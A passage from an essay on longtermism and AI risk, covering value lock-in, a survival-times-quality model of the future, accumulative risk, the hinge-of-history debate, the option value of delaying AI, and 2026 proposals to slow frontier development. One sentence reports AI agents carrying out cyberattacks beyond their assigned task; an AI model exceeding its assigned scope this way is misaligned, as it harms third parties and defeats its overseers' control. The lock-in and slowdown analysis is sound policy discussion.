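- One scale. We can measure the value of every possible future in the same units.
- One chooser. Somebody can decide for everyone whether and when to go ahead.

Longtermists depend most on permanence, because an effect that a later generation can undo lasts only until they undo it.

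### How AI could make values last

Extinction is permanent with or without AI. It is harder to see how a set of values or a regime could be permanent, since every past empire has fallen or changed. MacAskill uses the term "value lock-in" for an event after which one set of values, or a fixed mix of several, stays in place for an enormous stretch of time.

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) gives the most detailed argument that AI could cause this. It argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual work a human can, would remove the usual reasons why institutions change or collapse. Two of these reasons are rebellion and death, which an AI police force and an ageless AI successor already deal with in Greaves and MacAskill's example of an authoritarian leader. Two others are more gradual. The meaning of written rules changes as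 new people interpret them, but founders could store an AI system that understood what they meant, and consult a fresh copy in every dispute. Records decay, but computers can compare several copies and repair any that differ.

Suppose each copy of the founders' rules has a 1% chance of corruption in any year, and every year machines restore the damaged copies to match the majority. With five copies, a majority would be corrupted in the same year about once in 100,000 years. With eleven, that would happen about once in two billion years. These figures hold only if the copies fail independently, and a faulty update sent to every site could corrupt them all at once.

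Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude that it would be technically possible for an institution backed by most of the world's economic and military power to pursue its goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. This does not mean it is likely. Rival powers might never agree to create such an institution, and nobody yet knows how to give an AI system goals that reliably stay the same. Progress on that problem would make AI safer, but it would also make it easier for anyone who gained control of the technology to lock in their own goals.

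### Whose values would last?

A longtermist might hope to lock in concern for future generations. Persson and Savulescu (2024), in *On the prospects of longtermism*, think this is unlikely because that concern would first have to become a leading ideal worldwide, and most people care much more about themselves, their families and the near future. MacAskill himself says he took a long time to accept longtermism.

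They also reject his main reason for optimism, that people sometimes do good for its own sake but rarely do harm for its own sake. They accept this, but point out that harm is much easier to cause. On any ordinary day, a driver could kill a crowd of people but couldn't save as many. Terrible futures could therefore arise by accident, or as side effects of people pursuing smaller benefits for their own group. Persson and Savulescu conclude that humanity needs moral enhancement, possibly by biological means, to make people less partial.

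Their argument is stronger against the lock-in of good values than against lock-in in general. A small group that controlled the most capable AI systems could lock in its values even if the rest of the world didn't share them. Moral enhancement would carry a similar danger, because a government that could make its citizens less partial could probably make them more obedient too.

A good society may also be less permanent than extinction, because people have to keep maintaining it. Surviving the arrival of AI might therefore not settle how the future goes, in which case later generations would still have to make it go well.

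### Survival may leave most of the value out of reach

Public debate tends to focus on extremes. Mudd's *The sirens of the AI apocalypse* contrasts a vividly imagined future, in which AI cures diseases and people leave Earth, with a catastrophe that most of us can barely picture. Forethought's *Better Futures* essays, by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, are about the wide range of outcomes in between.

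MacAskill and Trammell (2025), in *The basic case for better futures*, use a simple model:

value of the future = S × F

S is the chance that we survive, and F is the quality of the future if we do, as a share of the quality of the best feasible future. Moorhouse and MacAskill define the best feasible future as one where things go better than in 99.99% of the possibilities.

MacAskill thinks the chance that we survive (S) is probably above 80%, and the average value of the future if we do (F) is probably below 10% of the best feasible future. If S is exactly 80% and F exactly 10%, the expected value of the future is 8% of the best feasible one. Removing every risk to survival would raise this to 10%, a gain of two percentage points. Making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, which is 36 times as large. Raising F from 10% to just 12.5% would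 do as much good as removing every risk to survival.

F could be low even if nothing went dramatically wrong. One of the essays models value as the product of several factors, such as how well a society treats every being that matters and how it uses the resources of space. If there were five factors and each reached 60% of its potential, total value would be 0.6⁵, or about 8% of the maximum.

In the case of the government with its AI system, waiting twenty years raises the chance of survival from 95% to 99%. The quality figures below are invented.

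| Plan | S | F | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | 95% | 10% | 9.5% |
| Wait, and only safety improves | 99% | 10% | 9.9% |
| Deploy now, with control shared more widely | 95% | 12% | 11.4% |
| Wait, and one faction takes control of the system | 99% | 9% | 8.9% |

The best plan is to deploy now with wider control, and the worst is to wait and let a faction take over, even though both plans to wait have a higher probability of survival than either plan to deploy. The benefit of waiting disappears if quality falls from 10% to below about 9.6%.

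MacAskill adds that a world that barely escapes extinction is probably badly governed, so its future may be worse than average. If the worlds we saved had an F of 5%, removing every risk to survival would gain one percentage point instead of two.

The strongest objection, which MacAskill accepts, is that nobody knows how to raise F. On his figures, a dollar spent on quality does more good than a dollar spent on survival only if the share of the quality gap it closes is more than 1/36 of the share of the survival gap the other dollar closes. Even that low threshold may not be met, because attempts to improve a civilization's values could have no lasting effect or make things worse. MacAskill therefore claims only that the two kinds of work have roughly similar priority. He is more hopeful about specific measures, such as preventing a dictatorship after AGI and agreeing on rules for space and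 for the rights of digital minds.

The low figure for F also depends on how we measure value. According to a comment in *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, a future worth 0.001% of the best feasible one could be our own world with all the harm and pain removed. Someone who believes value has an upper limit might think such a future is already close to the maximum, and would then have little reason to work on F. If we can't put very different futures on a common scale, S × F has no definite value.

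### Disaster without a decisive moment

Ord describes an existential catastrophe as "a single decisive event" rather than a combination of events that are bad in sum. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this the decisive view and sets out an alternative, the accumulative view. On that view, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a shock it could once have survived causes a permanent collapse.

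Her example is set in 2040. AI-generated propaganda has made rational public debate almost impossible, and criminals use household devices to attack power grids. Governments watch their citizens so closely that people censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. These problems make one another worse. For example, unemployment makes people easier to manipulate, and distrust makes it harder for governments to respond to an attack.

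For example, suppose a major crisis has a 0.1% chance of destroying a healthy civilization, and each lasting disruption doubles that chance. After seven disruptions, the chance is 12.8%. The first adds only 0.1 percentage points and the seventh adds 6.4, so a regulator who assessed them one at a time would probably allow the early ones. Repairing any two of the seven would reduce the chance to 3.2%.

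Kasirzadeh doesn't estimate how likely her scenario is, and societies often recover from one disruption before the next arrives. A defender of the single-trajectory view could also treat the whole process as one long turning point, since it still ends in permanent collapse. But the two views have different practical consequences. If the danger comes from one future system, a government can concentrate on that system and perhaps delay it. Delaying the next system doesn't reduce the damage from those already in use if the danger accumulates, and thousands of companies and agencies then share responsibility for the result.

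### Is ours the most influential time?

If AI will settle the whole future, then people alive around now have extraordinary influence. Parfit wrote that we live during "the hinge of history." MacAskill (2020) doubts this in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* He measures a time's influence by how much expected good a given amount of resources can do if spent directly at that time rather than invested.

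One of his arguments starts from the number of people who may live in the future. If people settle 0.1% of the stars in the Milky Way, with as many people around each as now live on Earth, that number could be 10²⁴. Before considering any evidence about our own time, the chance that we are among the million most influential people is then 10⁶ ÷ 10²⁴, or one in a million trillion.

Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, replies that this calculation assumes that humanity survives. Most people who call this the hinge of history do so because they think it may not. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion is the last. That possibility alone gives us this chance of being among the most influential million:

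0.1 × (1 million ÷ 7.7 billion) ≈ 0.000013, or about 1 in 77,000

This is more than ten trillion times higher than MacAskill's figure. We have to calculate the chance for each possible future population and then take the average, which gives small populations much more influence on the result. Mogensen warns against averaging the population sizes first and then dividing by that average.

A starting probability of 1 in 77,000 is still low, but strong evidence, such as the invention of technologies that could kill everyone, could raise it a great deal. Nearly all of that 1 in 77,000 comes from the possibility that humanity dies out soon. If 10²⁴ people will live under values that our generation locks in, MacAskill's original figure still applies, so Mogensen's correction supports concern about extinction more than concern about lock-in.

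MacAskill also argues that influence has grown as people have learned more, so it will probably keep growing. An educated European in 1600 had little idea how large the future could be, and held moral beliefs we now find appalling. Mogensen objects that the comparison depends on an unclear distinction between spending and investing. MacAskill counts time spent recruiting more impartial altruists as investment, but apparently counts some other efforts to change a society's values as direct spending. People in 1600 may have had great influence through the beliefs and institutions they passed on.

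We also can't predict from the trend when it will end. If AI is about to lock in someone's values, influence would have grown until that point and then collapsed.

Rapid economic growth is another reason to think our time is unusual, because it can't continue at today's rate indefinitely. According to *Some initial thoughts on "Are We Living At The Hinge Of History"?*, a reader's notes on MacAskill's paper, MacAskill thinks this suggests that the most influential time is in the next few thousand years, not that it is now. He adds that rapid change may make it harder for altruists to plan.

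If he is right, altruists should often invest their money and let later generations spend it. At a 5% real return, a fund grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years. But this plan fails if AI destroys the fund or takes away its owners' influence in the meantime, so the case for investing also depends on whether AI's effects are permanent.

### When waiting is worth the risk

Decision-makers can also wait for better information. Suppose a government must choose how to use a very capable AI system and can't reverse the choice. The right choice is worth 100 and the wrong one is worth nothing. If the government commits now, it has a 60% chance of choosing correctly. If it waits, that chance rises to 90%, but it also runs a 10% risk of losing the ability to choose, perhaps because a rival acts first.

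- Commit now: 0.6 × 100 = 60
- Wait: 0.9 × 0.9 × 100 = 81

Economists call the extra value of keeping a decision open its option value. If a is the chance of choosing correctly now, b the chance after waiting and q the chance of losing the choice, waiting is better when:

q < 1 − a/b

The limit here is 1 − 60/90, or one-third. If waiting raised the chance of choosing correctly to only 65%, the limit would be about 8%.

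The limit on q also depends on what happens if the government loses the choice. If a rival would have a 50% chance of choosing correctly, waiting is better as long as q is below 75%. If losing the choice would lead to an outcome worth −100, as bad as the right choice is good, waiting is better only if q is below about 16%.

A government that waits once may be tempted to keep waiting. In the next table, the government learns less each decade than it did the decade before, and in any decade it may lose the ability to choose.

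| Decades waited | Chance of choosing correctly | Value if the risk of loss is 10% a decade | Value if it is 1% a decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60 | 60 |
| 1 | 75% | 67.5 | 74.3 |
| 2 | 85% | 68.9 | 83.3 |
| 3 | 90% | 65.6 | 87.3 |
| 4 | 92% | 60.4 | 88.4 |

With the higher risk, the best plan is to wait two decades and then decide, while with the lower risk it is worth waiting at least four decades.

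### The long reflection

Some longtermists would extend this reasoning to humanity as a whole. They propose a "long reflection," in which humanity would first make itself safe and then spend a long time considering what a good future would be before doing anything irreversible. MacAskill treats this as one possible form of "viatopia," a state of the world from which society can guide itself to a near-best future. In a viatopia, existential risk would be very low, people with different moral views could flourish, and society would make major decisions carefully.

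Even 10,000 years of reflection would use up only 0.001% of a billion-year future. The greater drawback is the risk of losing the choice along the way. If reflection raised the chance of choosing correctly from 60% to 90%, the total risk of losing the choice would have to stay below one-third for the delay to be worthwhile. Over 10,000 years, that is a risk of about 0.4% per century, which no political system has come close to achieving.

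A world stable enough for a long reflection would need institutions to stop any group from seizing power or settling space early. MacAskill calls this the lock-in paradox, because we need to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. Persson and Savulescu add that a society committed to tolerance might let intolerant groups grow until they could take over. One partial answer, proposed in *Better Futures*, is to make commitments explicitly temporary, although a rule that expires after 50 years can't protect a reflection that lasts 10,000 years.

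### The calls to slow down in 2026

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that many of the people building advanced AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone within a decade. The same month, Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up.

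The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* gives Amodei's reasons. AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, and AI agents had carried out cyberattacks beyond their assigned task in an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face. Amodei thought "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used the time well. He proposed that outside evaluators work permanently inside AI companies, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that governments then seek a global agreement.

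This is an argument from option value. Suppose advanced AI has an 80% chance of going well now, and two more years of research would raise that to 90%. By the formula, the delay is worthwhile if it carries less than an 11% chance of losing control of the outcome to someone else. If the research raised the chance only to 82%, the limit would be about 2.4%. These figures are invented, but they show why it matters how quickly researchers can learn. Amodei is optimistic about this because he thinks companies can still learn a great deal from current models.

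In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster. He argues that the risk depends on how companies build AI and how societies govern it. This view is compatible with the two-branch model, in which actions can change the probability of the good branch. But it is a useful correction to anyone who treats the risk as a fixed property of the technology and asks only whether to build it.

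Some critics want Amodei to go much further. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than the United States' lead over China. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China still seemed determined to race, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing to it. Amodei considers a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable." If ten years of research would raise the chance of a good outcome from 80% to 98%, Lifland's longer delay would be worthwhile as long as the risk of losing the choice stayed below about 2% a year.

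### Objections to waiting

Bostrom also raises the most common objection to slowing AI development, which is that less careful developers will not slow down. Amodei's three steps would reduce this danger by letting companies and countries check that their rivals had slowed down too.

However, governments' early response was poor. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported the proposal, but President Trump rejected a slowdown, and the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called it an attempt to preserve American dominance.

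Waiting also leads to some deaths. Mudd describes the investor Marc Andreessen's view that hesitation itself kills people who could have been saved. Amodei takes this concern seriously, since his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. At the current rate, about 124 million people will die during a two-year delay, though nobody knows how many of them faster AI progress would save. The option-value formula leaves out the deaths caused by waiting, so someone who gives them full weight needs a larger improvement in the odds to justify waiting than the formula requires.

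A pause could also have effects that are hard to reverse. Amodei wants to restrict exports of advanced chips to China so that China does not overtake the United States during a slowdown. If the restrictions worked, they might preserve the lead of a few American companies, including his own, which was preparing to sell shares to the public. Standards that the leading companies set together might also keep out newcomers. Bostrom's worry that a temporary ban might become permanent also applies. Automatic expiry dates and inspectors from several countries would reduce these risks, but they would also make the pause easier to break.

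### How to tell whether AI outcomes are reversible

Governments could test whether they can still withdraw AI systems that people depend on. Once a year, hospitals, banks and public agencies could switch off a widely used system for a few days, with warning, and record what stopped working. If each test did more damage than the last, society would be losing its ability to change course, even if no single event was decisive.

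Researchers could also test whether AI systems preserve goals as well as Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect. They could give a system a harmless but unusual preference, then let each system help train its successor for ten generations. Lock-in would look harder to achieve if the preference faded or outsiders could easily remove it, and easier if the preference survived every attempt to train it away.

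Political scientists could compare how often governments that rely heavily on AI surveillance and earlier dictatorships survive the death of a leader, mass protests or an economic crisis. If both fell about equally often, that would be evidence against the idea that AI could make a regime permanent, but only weak evidence, because much more capable AI might be better at keeping a regime in power.

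Recovery times would help test the accumulative view. Some ecosystems recover more slowly from small shocks as they approach a tipping point. If public trust, employment and essential services took longer to recover after each AI-related disruption, the damage would probably be accumulating.

How governments handled temporary limits on AI would also provide evidence. If they lifted the limits once developers met the agreed safety conditions, a pause would look like a way to keep options open. If they kept renewing the limits after that, the pause itself would be turning into a form of lock-in.
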